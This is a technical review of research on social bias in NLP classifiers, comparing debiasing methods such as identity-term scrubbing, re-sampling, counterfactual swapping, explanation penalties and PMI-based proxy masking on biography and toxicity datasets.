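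| First task → second task | Second task only | Both, no debiasing | Both, debiasing in the first | Second task only, with debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab → Gab (separate halves) | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront → Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab → Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| BIOS → BIOS (separate halves) | 13.8 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 9.6 |
| BIOS → coreference | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 | – |

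Debiasing clearly carried over between the two halves of the Gab data. When the second dataset was different, most of the improvement came from the extra round of training, and debiasing added less than two points, within the variation between runs. On BIOS, debiasing added 0.6 points. For coreference, the debiased model did better than the model with an ordinary first round of training but worse than a model fine-tuned on coreference alone.

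The method did better with dialect. Jin and colleagues debiased a model on one collection of tweets, fine-tuned it on another, and tested it on tweets in African American English, nearly all of them harmless. It correctly classified 81.2% of them as harmless, compared with 78.8% for ordinary fine-tuning and at most 77.5% when they debiased directly on the second collection. Results were less stable when they tried to treat three kinds of bias in a single model. With one combination of methods, five of six runs produced a coreference system that barely worked.

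Jin and colleagues also looked at why debiasing lasts through a second round of training. In the debiased hate speech model, identity terms had little influence on the prediction, and the gradient of that influence was also small, so the second round had little tendency to restore it. Freezing the debiased network did not reliably preserve the benefit, since it reduced bias on Gab but increased it on Stormfront, and it lowered accuracy on both.

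These findings conflict less with those of Steed and colleagues than the papers' titles imply. SentDebias changes associations between words before the model has learned any task. Jin and colleagues used labelled examples to teach the model not to treat identity terms as evidence of hate speech, and the benefit was greatest when the next task required the same decision. Both papers suggest that labelled data strongly influence a classifier's bias.

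### Adapting a model by prompting

Large language models can classify text without fine-tuning, using a prompt that describes the task and sometimes includes a few solved examples. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested whether bias transfers in this setting in *Bias after Prompting*. They used four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The task was coreference resolution, in which the models had to identify which of two occupations a pronoun referred to. Half of the 3,160 test sentences were grammatically ambiguous.

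One study measured how much more often models chose each of 40 occupations when the pronoun was male than when it was female, first using their next-word probabilities and then using their answers to multiple-choice prompts. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or more in every model. In a separate question-answering test, the correlations were at least 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality.

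Even so, the amount of bias could change a great deal. In the largest Llama model, the average difference between male and female pronouns fell from 22% to 10% with a prompt that contained no examples, while the occupations kept nearly the same order. With 100 examples chosen to contradict stereotypes, weighted towards the most biased occupations, the smaller Llama model's average also fell, from 28% to 15%, and the correlation was still 0.91. One debiasing prompt reduced that model's average to 6% and weakened the correlation to 0.69, but correlations stayed above 0.9 in Mistral and Falcon.

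Sivakumar and colleagues present their result as a correction to earlier work, though they state that it shows correlation rather than cause. The correction is narrower than it appears, because they compared a model with itself on the same sentences, with no new training data that could introduce other stereotypes. A close match is therefore unsurprising. The result still matters to anyone who classifies text by prompting, since the pre-trained model is the main source of bias in that case.

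### Unlearning compared with changing the data

In *Intrinsic Meets Extrinsic Fairness*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) compared an upstream and a downstream remedy on the same tasks of predicting people's employment, income and credit risk. They converted census and credit records into sentences such as "sex is male. age is 27" and gave them to three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Unlike the biographies in BIOS, these texts state the person's sex outright.

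Concept unlearning targets bias from pre-training. It trains the model on questions such as "Who are wealthy?", lowering the probability of the stereotyped answer ("men") and raising that of the opposite answer ("women"). An additional loss term, (P(men) − P(women))², keeps the two probabilities close so that the stereotype does not reverse, and another keeps the model's general behaviour near the original. Counterfactual data augmentation targets bias in the fine-tuning data by adding a copy of each record with the sex changed.

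Unlearning worked well by the upstream measure. For questions about poverty, it reduced Llama-3.1's gap between the two answers from 0.560 to 0.059. The effect on the employment task depended on how the researchers used the model. They either froze it and trained a simple classifier on its representations, or fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The figures below are the differences between the shares of women and men the Llama-based classifier predicted to be employed.

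| Use of Llama-3.1 | No remedy | Data augmentation | Unlearning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.045 | 0.050 |

The abstract reports an improvement of up to 82%, which comes from using both remedies on the frozen model instead of data augmentation alone (the difference fell from 0.080 to 0.014). Unlearning by itself reduced the difference by about 15%. In the fine-tuned classifier, both remedies together barely reduced it.

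Other results are mixed. For fine-tuned Phi-3, a smaller model, the equalized-odds gap on the income task fell from 0.399 to 0.362 with unlearning and to 0.305 with data augmentation. On the small German credit dataset, unlearning increased fine-tuned Llama's gap from 0.130 to 0.240. Arzaghi and colleagues recommend early mitigation, but their data support this mainly for frozen models.

### Why the studies disagree

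Whether bias from pre-training persists probably depends a good deal on how much the adaptation changes the model. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, and the original pattern of bias survives almost intact. When Steed and colleagues fine-tuned all of RoBERTa on hundreds of thousands of biographies, the original pattern made little difference to the result. *From Global to Local* (2025) offers support from models that process images. It examined several versions of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, and found that bias transferred inconsistently. After training for a downstream task, even the least similar pair of models was 2.89 standard deviations above the average similarity of the pre-trained models. If enough training makes different models converge, their original biases will predict little about the result.

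Both the content and the amount of training data matter. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow many kinds of requests, also changes the weights, but Sivakumar and colleagues found correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 between occupational biases before and after it. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tracked stereotype scores across more than 780 saved versions of language models. In a model with a billion parameters, most of the bias appeared within the first 7% of pre-training, and later instruction tuning changed it little. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) swapped the instruction data of two models and found that their biases still depended mainly on pre-training, although these were reasoning errors rather than social biases.

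Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pre-training. But their evidence concerns a model's preference between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, not a classifier trained for a specific task. BIOS contains thousands of examples that link descriptions of men and women to occupations, so fine-tuning on it repeatedly teaches the associations that the bias measure detects. General instruction data rarely teaches them so directly.

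Word counts in fine-tuning data do not always predict how the data will change a model's bias. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, the odds that the story-writing model made a character female roughly tripled over its later training, although carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to be women. Yet the instruction data contained only 7.7% more female words than male words, and its mentions of the occupations studied were mostly male.

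Sivakumar and colleagues attribute part of the conflict to earlier researchers using different measures before and after adaptation. Mismatched measures can hide a relationship, but they cannot explain the main result of Steed and colleagues, who used the same measure to compare the downstream errors of altered and unaltered models.

Model size is harder to rule out. The experiments that found the least transfer used models with little more than 100 million parameters, while the prompting experiments used models at least 50 times as large. Arzaghi and colleagues fine-tuned larger models, but trained only the matrices that LoRA adds. None of these studies altered a model with billions of parameters and then fine-tuned all its weights on a task such as BIOS, so their results don't separate the effect of size from that of the training method.

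## Removing identity terms from the text

If a classifier misjudges texts because they contain "she" or "gay", the simplest remedy is to remove those words from the texts. Researchers call this scrubbing. It needs only a list of words and a program that deletes them, and it doesn't change the network or the training procedure.

Studies differ in which words they remove. On BIOS, De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted the person's first name and the words "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms", but not words such as "wife" and "actress". Panda and colleagues replaced each identity term with BERT's mask token, and report that an underscore works about as well. On WIKI, they used Dixon and colleagues' list of identity terms.

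Some studies remove identity terms only from the training text, so the classifier learns its task without them but still encounters them in the texts it later classifies. Others also remove them from every new text before classifying it. Two comments that differ only in an identity term then become identical and must get the same score. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) includes this approach among its methods as "blindness".

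Several other remedies are easy to confuse with scrubbing. Re-sampling leaves each text unchanged but changes how many texts from each group the model is trained on, for example by dropping biographies of male surgeons until there are as many women as men. Counterfactual swapping adds a copy of each text with the identity term replaced by a counterpart, such as "he" for "she". A penalty on reliance keeps the term in the text but increases the training loss when the model bases its prediction on that term.

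### One treatment, two results

Panda and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with and without scrubbing on both tasks and averaged the results over five runs.

| | Without scrubbing | With scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| BIOS: accuracy | 86.04% | 85.90% |
| BIOS: root mean square TPR gap | 0.145 | 0.103 |
| BIOS: correlation of gap with share of women | 0.818 | 0.720 |
| WIKI, madlibs: mean FPR | 7.31% | 7.69% |
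| WIKI, madlibs: spread of FPR | 23.89 points | 24.20 points |
| WIKI, held-out comments: mean FPR | 3.55% | 3.44% |
| WIKI, held-out comments: spread of FPR | 4.33 points | 4.17 points |

Removing identity terms shrank the gap on BIOS by 29% with almost no loss of accuracy, but had no effect on WIKI. The mean rate on madlibs rose slightly, but by less than it varied from run to run.

The BIOS figures are hard to interpret because it is unclear what scrubbing removed. Panda and colleagues write that they used a version of the dataset in which underscores had already replaced names and pronouns, yet they list scrubbing as a separate treatment and do not explain what was left to scrub. They say that changing underscores to mask tokens should make no difference, but the drop of 0.042 is far larger than the variation between runs (0.003 to 0.005). The baseline model most likely saw biographies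 with their pronouns intact. The researchers must have had such text, because they counted how often other words occur alongside "he" and "she". In that case, 0.145 is the gap for ordinary biographies, and the table shows the effect of masking pronouns. If the baseline text had already lost its pronouns, something else caused the drop, and the table does not measure the effect of scrubbing.

Other work at least supports the direction of the effect. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found smaller gaps after deleting the gendered words. *What's in a Name?* (2019) tested a different debiasing method on both the original and scrubbed versions of BIOS. The method reduced the root mean square gap from 0.173 to 0.165 on the original biographies and by even less on the scrubbed ones, probably because scrubbing had already removed much of what the method could act on.

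Panda and colleagues must have masked identity terms only in the training text, because the WIKI figures show a 24-point spread in false positive rates across terms. Madlibs puts every identity term into the same templates, so masking the terms in the test sentences as well would have made those sentences identical and reduced the spread to zero.

### Scrubbing with and without pre-training

Steed and colleagues had already found the same failure in RoBERTa. They removed identity terms from either the toxic comments or all comments in WIKI, and repeated this with a network that started from random weights. The table shows how closely these models' biases across identity terms correlated with those of the ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa.

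| Terms removed from | Pre-trained | Not pre-trained |
|---|---|---|
| No comments | 1 | 0.64 |
| Toxic comments | 0.99 | −0.11 |
| All comments | 0.93 | 0.09 |

Removing identity terms barely changed the pattern of bias in the pre-trained model. Without pre-training, removing every mention eliminated the pattern, and the biases scattered around zero. A few remaining mentions of a term such as "gay" were enough to bring the bias back. Baksi and colleagues repeated the experiment with BERT and reached the same conclusion.

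A network without pre-training is still too inaccurate on WIKI to be a practical alternative. It is also somewhat unclear what Steed and colleagues removed, because one passage in their paper describes deleting whole comments that mention a term and another describes deleting the mentions. Either way, the term does not appear in the fine-tuning data.

### Why the classifier still flags "gay"

Steed and colleagues offer a speculative explanation. During pre-training, RoBERTa processes a lot of web text that uses "gay" as an insult, so its vector for the word comes to resemble those of other insults. Fine-tuning on scrubbed comments then trains the network to give insults high toxicity scores. Because "gay" never appears in these comments, fine-tuning neither corrects its vector nor gives the classifier examples of harmless uses, so the classifier flags new comments that contain the word.

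A network without pre-training starts with a random vector for "gay", and the vector stays random when the word is scrubbed from the training text. The word then raises or lowers the score arbitrarily, which would explain why the biases were scattered around zero.

As evidence, Steed and colleagues note that their model labels the word "gay" on its own as toxic. They do not say whether this model was fine-tuned on scrubbed comments. If it wasn't, it could have learned the association from WIKI. Their regression is better evidence. In the models fine-tuned on scrubbed comments, terms that had more negative sentence completions before fine-tuning still had higher false positive rates afterwards. The coefficient was 0.57, almost the same as the 0.59 for the model fine-tuned on ordinary comments. Panda and colleagues add that words which often occur with an identity term can act as proxies for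 it.

Steed and colleagues also write that in pre-trained models fine-tuned on scrubbed comments, the false positive rate for an identity term falls by 7.2% when the term is mentioned 10% less often. This seems to contradict the findings above, but the number matches a regression coefficient of 0.716 for a different variable, the share of a term's mentions that are toxic. It most likely means that a term with a toxic share ten percentage points lower than another's had a false positive rate about 7% lower. The regression also gives each model its own baseline, so it compares terms within a model and provides little evidence about what happens when researchers delete more mentions. The coefficient for how common a term is has the opposite sign, so reading it as an effect of deletion would mean that scrubbing raises the false positive rate.

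### Masking the terms at use as well

If an identity term's pre-trained vector causes the problem, removing the term from the text being classified should reduce false alarms. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT to detect hate speech in 24,353 posts from Gab, and removed 25 identity terms from both the training and the test text. To measure false alarms, they collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contain the terms and, they assume, no hate speech outside quotations. They also tried a weak and a strong penalty on the classifier's reliance on the terms. All figures are percentages, averaged over ten runs.

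| Treatment | Precision on Gab | Recall on Gab | F1 on Gab | Articles correctly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| Terms removed | 67.6 | 60.1 | 63.4 | 89.8 |
| Weak penalty | 70.2 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| Strong penalty | 64.3 | 69.4 | 66.7 | 90.1 |

Removing the terms cut the share of wrongly flagged articles from 22.2% to 10.2%, as expected from the explanation. It also made the classifier miss about 25 more of the 372 hateful posts in the test set, though this is a rough estimate because recall varied by about seven points between runs. The classifier misses more posts because some become ambiguous without the group's name. For example, "Keep them out of our schools" could then refer to phones.

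The evidence for this explanation is limited. When Kennedy and colleagues trained on posts from Stormfront and removed ten terms, the share of articles correctly left unflagged rose only from 92.3% to 92.5%, perhaps because there were few false alarms to begin with. They also did not try scrubbing the training text alone. The difference between successful and unsuccessful scrubbing therefore comes from comparing studies that used different data and definitions of abuse.

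Anyone who masks terms at use should ignore the spread on madlibs, which is then zero by construction.

### Deleting what people say about themselves

One objection to scrubbing is that it deletes the words people use to describe themselves. "I am a gay man" becomes "I am a man", and the classifier no longer has access to whatever the writer wanted to say about being gay. In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) discuss a related case, in which blocklists meant to keep a system from producing harmful speech can also prevent it from talking about race. They define erasure as giving something less emphasis than it would have in a better alternative, where "better" means doing less to reproduce an unjust pattern. A claim of erasure has to specify what disappears, where, and compared with what.

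Scrubbing removes the term only from the copy that the classifier processes, so readers of the website still see the comment as its author wrote it. Without scrubbing, the classifier may flag "I am a gay man" as toxic, and the website then deletes the whole comment. If scrubbing lets the comment through, gay people are more visible on the website than they would be otherwise.

That reply depends on how well scrubbing works. On WIKI, scrubbing the training text did not reduce false alarms, so it brought no gain in visibility to justify it. Masking identity terms when the model is used does reduce false alarms, at least on Gab, but it lets more hate speech through, some of it aimed at the same people. Liu and colleagues also point out that erasure can happen during development, for instance when people select training data. If developers drop every comment that mentions a group, they also drop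 the group's ordinary conversation.

### Balancing the groups

Re-sampling deletes no words, but its results are mixed. Steed and colleagues balanced the two sets of pronouns within each occupation in BIOS by dropping biographies from the larger group, duplicating those from the smaller one, or combining the two methods. The biases of RoBERTa fine-tuned on the balanced data still correlated at 0.94 with those of the model fine-tuned on the original data. Re-sampling worked no better on BERT in experiments by Baksi and colleagues.

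Orgad and colleagues, however, found signs that balancing stops the last layer from using gender. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) report an even clearer success in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*. They fine-tuned six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters to tell attorneys from paralegals in BIOS, using training data in which one gender made up 95% of one occupation and 5% of the other. They reversed these proportions in the test data. The models' average AUC was 0.271, far worse than guessing, because gender now pointed to the wrong occupation. Models fine-tuned on balanced data reached 0.938.

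Pronouns may explain the difference. Steed and colleagues removed them before balancing, as did Baksi and colleagues, but the other two teams seem to have left them in. If the text contains "she", balancing a skewed dataset stops the word from being a useful clue to the occupation. Without pronouns, only the differences in how biographies describe men and women remain, and balancing does not change those. The strength of the skew could also matter, since Matton and colleagues created a far more extreme skew than most occupations in BIOS have.

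### Swapping terms, or penalising reliance on them

Counterfactual swapping aims to show the model that the label stays the same when the group changes. Its weak point is the quality of the copies, since a program that simply exchanges words can produce bad grammar or false statements. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, therefore used language models to write swaps that fit the context. They also filtered out stereotypes, then fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the cleaned text. The data became less biased by their measures, but the models did not consistently do better on bias benchmarks. These benchmarks test general stereotypes, so the result doesn't show whether swapping would narrow the gaps between groups in a classifier's errors. Arzaghi and colleagues did measure a classifier's decisions, and in their employment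 task, swapping the sex in each record made little difference.

In toxicity data, swapping identity terms may also change the correct label. For example, changing "that's so gay" to "that's so Buddhist" removes the insult, so keeping the label "toxic" trains the model on a mislabeled example.

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* also studies counterfactual logit pairing, a penalty based on swapping. During training, the model processes a text and its swapped version, and the loss grows with the difference between the two outputs. The same objection applies, because the method penalizes every difference, including justified ones.

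The penalty of Kennedy and colleagues needs no swapped text. It is the explanation regularisation that Jin and colleagues later used. Kennedy and colleagues calculate the importance of a term *p* as

φ(*p*) = E[*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *p*)]

Here *s* is the difference between the model's scores for "hate" and "not hate", and E is an average over versions of the sentence in which a language model has replaced the words around the term *p*. Averaging over many contexts isolates what the term contributes by itself. The penalty pushes that contribution towards zero, but the term can still affect the score in combination with other words, such as when a group's name appears next to "vermin".

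With the strong penalty, the Gab classifier passed about as many news articles as it did with the terms removed, and it caught 69.4% of the hateful posts instead of 60.1%. However, it raised more false alarms on Gab itself, where precision fell to 64.3%. The weak penalty did slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning on every measure, but it removed only about a quarter of the false alarms on news articles. A simpler penalty that masks the term without varying its context had an F1 of 64.1, hardly better than deletion. Kennedy and colleagues also ranked words by their average influence on the hate score. After training with the penalty, "muslim" dropped 1,855 places and "infection" rose 2,556, so the model apparently relied more on the language used about a group than on its name.

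All these methods depend on somebody listing the right words. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) compares Kennedy and colleagues' penalty with one that needs no list, and finds that the older penalty works less well when its list omits identity terms. The newer penalty applies to every word. It penalises low attention entropy, which occurs when a word's representation draws on only a few words in the sentence, and so makes the model use more of the context.

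### Averaging predictions over edited inputs

Except for masking at use, the methods above all require training. Matton and colleagues propose counterfactual test-time augmentation, which corrects an already trained model's predictions. For each biography, a second language model (Claude Opus) writes one version about a man and one about a woman, changing only what expresses gender. The method then averages the classifier's probabilities for the two versions. Because every prediction uses both versions, the gender in the original biography does not affect the result, provided the weights in the average do not depend on it.

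The weights still matter. Matton and colleagues assume that, within an occupation, gender is unrelated to the rest of the biography. They prove that the classifier's log-odds for a version with gender *s* are then

logit *f*\*(*x*) + λ(*s*), where λ(*s*) = log [P(*s* | attorney) / P(*s* | paralegal)]

and *f*\*(*x*) is the probability of "attorney" based on the job-related content alone. Suppose that women make up 5% of the attorneys and 95% of the paralegals in the training data, and that the content of a biography supports "attorney" with a probability of 0.8. The classifier gives the male version 0.99 and the female version 0.17. A plain average is 0.58, which is too low. Any fixed weights nevertheless rank biographies in the same order as *f*\*, so the AUC does not suffer. To get back to 0.8, the male version needs a weight of 0.77, the probability that a person with this job-related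 content is a man in the training data. Matton and colleagues estimate this weight from how probable the language model finds each version of the text.

The table shows results for models fine-tuned to predict both the biography's words and its label. Calibration error measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the actual frequencies, so lower is better.

| Treatment | AUC | Calibration error |
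|---|---|---|
| None | 0.271 | 0.572 |
| Gender references removed at use | 0.919 | 0.079 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.913 | 0.176 |
| Average with estimated weights | 0.930 | 0.051 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced data | 0.938 | 0.067 |

Removing gender references at inference time, with a language model instead of a word list, did nearly as well as the best average. In models fine-tuned only on the labels, removal reached an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.945 for averaging with equal weights and 0.814 for averaging with estimated weights. Matton and colleagues therefore add checks that choose between equal and estimated weights without labelled data. In models without fine-tuning, which had much less bias to correct, averaging raised the AUC from 0.762 to 0.792 and removal raised it to 0.785.

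Averaging requires extra queries for every text, and the user has to know in advance which attribute to edit. With a list of 50 identity terms, each comment would need up to 50 versions. Matton and colleagues did not test the method on toxicity or report TPR gaps. Their assumption about gender is also doubtful for BIOS, where classifiers still treat men and women differently after the pronouns are removed. If a surgeon's biography mentions a women's college or a charity for mothers, an editor that changes only names and pronouns will leave those words in both versions.

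## Masking proxy words, and other uses of dropout

Deleting "she" from a biography does little to hide a woman's gender if the next sentence mentions a husband. "Husband" is a proxy word, meaning one that is not on the list of identity terms but occurs so often with one of them that a model can infer the group from it. Panda and colleagues' method, D-BIAS, therefore uses a form of word dropout that replaces both identity terms and proxy words in the fine-tuning text with a mask token. On WIKI, where masking only the identity terms in the training text had failed, D-BIAS cut the mean false positive rate on template sentences by three quarters.

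Whether a word counts as a proxy depends on which words are listed as identity terms. Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, noticed that the ready-made scrubbed version of BIOS omits only a very limited set of gendered words, so they added many more gendered words and first names to the list for their own experiments. With a list like theirs, "husband" would be an identity term rather than a proxy, and ordinary scrubbing would remove it.

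### Why proxies might matter after pre-training

Panda and colleagues suspect that pre-training ties identity terms to the words that usually accompany them. BERT learns to predict masked words from their neighbours, so it uses "wife" to predict "his" and "his" to predict "wife". After many such examples, each word's vector carries information about the other. Fine-tuning on scrubbed text could then still teach the classifier to link the group with a label through proxies such as "wife". A network that starts from random weights has no such ties, which would explain why scrubbing worked for Steed and colleagues only without pre-training.

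This is a hypothesis, and the result also fits Steed and colleagues' explanation that pre-training gives "gay" a vector close to those of insults. The two explanations differ on where masking should help. If proxies do harm by revealing the group, masking them in comments that mention the group should be enough. If the problem is the closeness to insults, masking the insults in all comments should help more, because the classifier would then never learn to penalise that region of the vector space.

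### From word counts to masks

D-BIAS begins by counting how often each word in the training text occurs together with each identity term. On WIKI, there are about 50 terms. On BIOS, the he/him pronouns count as one term and the she/her pronouns as another. The program then calculates the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of word *w* and term *a*, which compares how often they occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

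PMI(*w*; *a*) = log [*p*(*w*, *a*) / (*p*(*w*) *p*(*a*))]

Dividing PMI by −log *p*(*w*, *a*) gives the normalised version, nPMI. It is 1 if *w* and *a* always occur together, 0 if they are independent, and close to −1 if they never occur together.

Suppose a term occurs in 50 of 1,000 comments, a word in 40, and both in 20. By chance, they would share two comments (0.05 × 0.04 × 1,000), so they occur together ten times as often as expected. The PMI is log 10 ≈ 2.30, and dividing it by −log 0.02 ≈ 3.91 gives an nPMI of about 0.59.

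D-BIAS finds each word's highest score with any identity term and masks the word throughout the training text if that score reaches a threshold θ. With a threshold of 0.5, the word in the example would disappear from all 40 comments, including the 20 without the identity term. Panda and colleagues exempt punctuation and very common words such as "the", then fine-tune the model as usual. They tried thresholds from 0 to 0.7 on WIKI and from 0.01 to 0.9 on BIOS, and counted shared occurrences either within sentences or within whole documents. They kept the settings with the best accuracy on validation data.

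A mask token has an advantage over deletion because it leaves the remaining words in their places, while deletion changes the syntax of the sentence. *COFT* (2026) describes a method for masking identity terms and detected proxies while a large language model generates text. It adds that swapping in another group's name would introduce new information.

Many of the highest-scoring words are predictable. On BIOS, "software" and "computers" are associated with men and "yoga" with women. On WIKI, "Hindi" and "Bihar" are associated with "Indian", and "monks" with "Buddhist". The list for "gay" includes "lesbian" and "sexuality", but also slurs and words like "sucks" and "die". Other entries look accidental, such as "tautological" for "Jewish" and "divorce-divorce-divorce" for "Muslim".

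The accidental associations arise because the formula favours rare words. A misspelling that occurs in only one of WIKI's 96,000 training comments scores 0.46 if that comment also contains "gay", which appears in 0.5% of comments. If the comment contains "queer", which appears in 0.06%, the misspelling scores 0.65, which is higher than the score in the worked example. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that such sparse pairs can dominate the scores. Masking one misspelling has little effect, but a threshold low enough to catch common proxies may also remove thousands of rare words.

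### Three variants and a control

The first variant replaces the threshold with chance. If *s*(*w*) is a word's highest score with any identity term, the program masks the word with probability

*p*(*w*) = (*s*(*w*) − min) / (max − min)

where min and max are the lowest and highest scores in the data. The purpose is to mask strong proxies often and weak ones seldom, but the formula also removes unrelated words. If the scores run from −0.3 to 0.7, a word with a score of 0, which has no connection with any identity term, has a 30% chance of disappearing. If pairs that never meet count as −1, the chance rises to 59%. Taking the highest of some 50 scores makes matters worse, because most words will have a positive score with at least one term by luck.

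The other two variants mask a word only if it is associated with an identity term in the same document. One masks the *k* highest-scoring words for each identity term mentioned, with *k* set to 5, 10 or 20. The other masks words at random, with probabilities calculated as above but only from the scores for the identity term mentioned. A slur associated with "gay" therefore stays in comments that mention none of the listed groups.

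Panda and colleagues also ran a control that masked 30% of all words at random. If this worked as well as D-BIAS, identifying the proxy words would be unnecessary.

### Results on biographies

The BIOS results are averages over five runs.

| Masking during fine-tuning | Accuracy | Root mean square TPR gap | Correlation of gap with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.04% | 0.145 | 0.818 |
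| D-BIAS | 84.40% | 0.088 | 0.728 |
| Random, by score | 84.67% | 0.112 | 0.738 |
| Top *k* per document | 85.93% | 0.105 | 0.719 |
| Random per document | 85.90% | 0.101 | 0.719 |
| Uniform 30% | 85.36% | 0.110 | 0.741 |

D-BIAS reduced the gap by 39%, more than any other treatment. Much of the improvement came from the occupations with the largest gaps. The gap for the occupation "model" fell from about 36 percentage points to 12, and the gap for pastors fell from 21 to 9.5. These two occupations, out of 28, account for roughly two fifths of the fall in the mean squared gap.

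However, the control weakens the case for the proxy hypothesis. Masking words at random, without any information about gender, reduced the gap to 0.110 and achieved about 60% of D-BIAS's improvement. The version that masks at random by score did no better than the control, as expected if it mostly removes unrelated words.

Masking the identity terms alone reduced the gap to 0.103. Masking proxy words as well reduced it by a further 0.015, but only when the program masked them in every biography. Both per-document versions were within 0.002 of plain scrubbing. Masking proxies in every biography also lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points compared with scrubbing, or about 1,500 more mistakes in the 100,000 test biographies. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the use, but the gain is modest for a method promoted mainly as better than scrubbing. All of these comparisons are also subject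 to the uncertainty about whether the baseline biographies still contained pronouns.

### Results on Wikipedia comments

On WIKI, the choice of words mattered much more. The table gives false positive rates, first on madlibs and then on the held-out comments.

| Masking during fine-tuning | Madlibs: mean FPR | Madlibs: spread across terms | Held-out: mean FPR | Held-out: spread across terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
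| None | 7.31% | 23.89 points | 3.55% | 4.33 points |
| D-BIAS | 1.81% | 6.52 points | 1.69% | 3.31 points |
| Random, by score | 5.42% | 20.24 points | 3.52% | 4.87 points |
| Top *k* per document | 3.81% | 16.35 points | 3.58% | 4.43 points |
| Random per document | 5.03% | 18.92 points | 3.42% | 4.37 points |
| Uniform 30% | 7.72% | 23.82 points | 4.87% | 6.07 points |

D-BIAS was the only treatment that clearly helped on real comments. The rate for "homosexual" fell from 8.2% to 3.5%, although that probably means one or two flagged comments instead of three. Uniform masking did not help on either test and made false alarms more frequent on real comments.

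Masking the top words within each comment roughly halved the mean rate on madlibs but did not solve the problem for "gay" and "homosexual", the two worst cases. D-BIAS greatly reduced the rates for both. This result fits Steed and colleagues' explanation better than the proxy hypothesis, because the main difference between the two treatments is that D-BIAS also masks slurs in comments that mention no group. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the per-comment version masks at most 20 words for each term and D-BIAS has no limit.

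If D-BIAS works by hiding slurs during training, the classifier should become worse at recognising abuse, and the results suggest that it does. On real comments that mention a group, D-BIAS more than halved the false positive rate, yet the mean accuracy across groups fell from 90.68% to 89.77%. Since accuracy fell despite fewer false positives, the classifier almost certainly missed more abuse. Half of the madlibs sentences seem to be toxic, since the untreated classifier flagged practically every sentence with "gay" and was right on about half of those. If so, the group accuracies and false positive rates imply that the untreated classifier missed about 9% of toxic sentences and the one trained with D-BIAS about 12%.

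The results also varied widely between runs. On madlibs, the mean false positive rate was 1.81%, with a variation of 1.63 points across five runs, and the spread was 6.52 points, with a variation of 5.21. The differences between terms must have been almost zero in some runs and still large in others. Anyone using the method would need to train several classifiers and test each one.

Panda and colleagues also report their most important result inconsistently. In their text, D-BIAS reduced the false positive rate for "gay" on madlibs from 100% to 38%, but in the figure caption the reduced rate is about 18%. They report an accuracy of 83% for sentences with "gay", which fits the lower number. Half the sentences are harmless, so a false positive rate of 38% would by itself cause errors in 19% of all sentences, more than the 17% the classifier got wrong.

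The overall accuracies in their WIKI tables contain another error. The numbers in brackets should measure variation between runs, but they look like error rates, because each one and the accuracy beside it add up to almost exactly 100. The accuracies are also doubtful. Every term is equally common in madlibs, so overall accuracy there should equal the average across terms, which is 91.75% for the untreated classifier. The table gives 95.88%, halfway between that figure and 100%, and every other row shows nearly the same pattern. A program probably averaged each real accuracy with 100%. If the same happened with the held-out comments, D-BIAS reduced accuracy on them from about 96.9% to 96.1%, twice the drop in the table. The false positive rates show no sign of this problem.

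Choosing θ and *k* by validation accuracy may also have excluded settings that reduced the gaps more, because using biased cues raises a classifier's accuracy on biased data. A curve showing bias and accuracy at each threshold would have been more informative than one selected point.

### Why random masking leaves the skew in place

Uniform masking failed on WIKI because it left the association between "gay" and toxicity unchanged. Based on Dixon and colleagues' counts, an estimated 58% of the comments containing "gay" are toxic. Hiding 30% of all words at random hides "gay" about as often in harmless comments as in toxic ones, so about 58% of the comments where the word is still visible are toxic. The classifier therefore has the same reason as before to treat it as evidence of abuse. It also has fewer other words to go on, which may be why false alarms on real comments increased.

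The same reasoning applies to masking identity terms only some of the time. Zueva, Kabirova and Kalaidin tried this on 100,000 comments from a Russian social network in *Reducing Unintended Identity Bias in Russian Hate Speech Detection* (2020). During training, they replaced words from a list of 214 with an "unknown word" token half the time. The list included words for women, Jews and gay people, and also words such as "admin" that often occur in abuse. Their classifier was a small attention network with pre-trained word vectors, not a fine-tuned language model.

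They also tried adding 25,000 texts from a language model trained on news, fairy tales and literature. Each text began with a word from the list, and they assumed the texts would usually be harmless. The bias score below combines AUC measures for the different groups, and higher is better.

| Training | Bias score | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Half of listed words masked | 0.61 | 0.65 |
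| Generated texts added | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Both | 0.67 | 0.76 |

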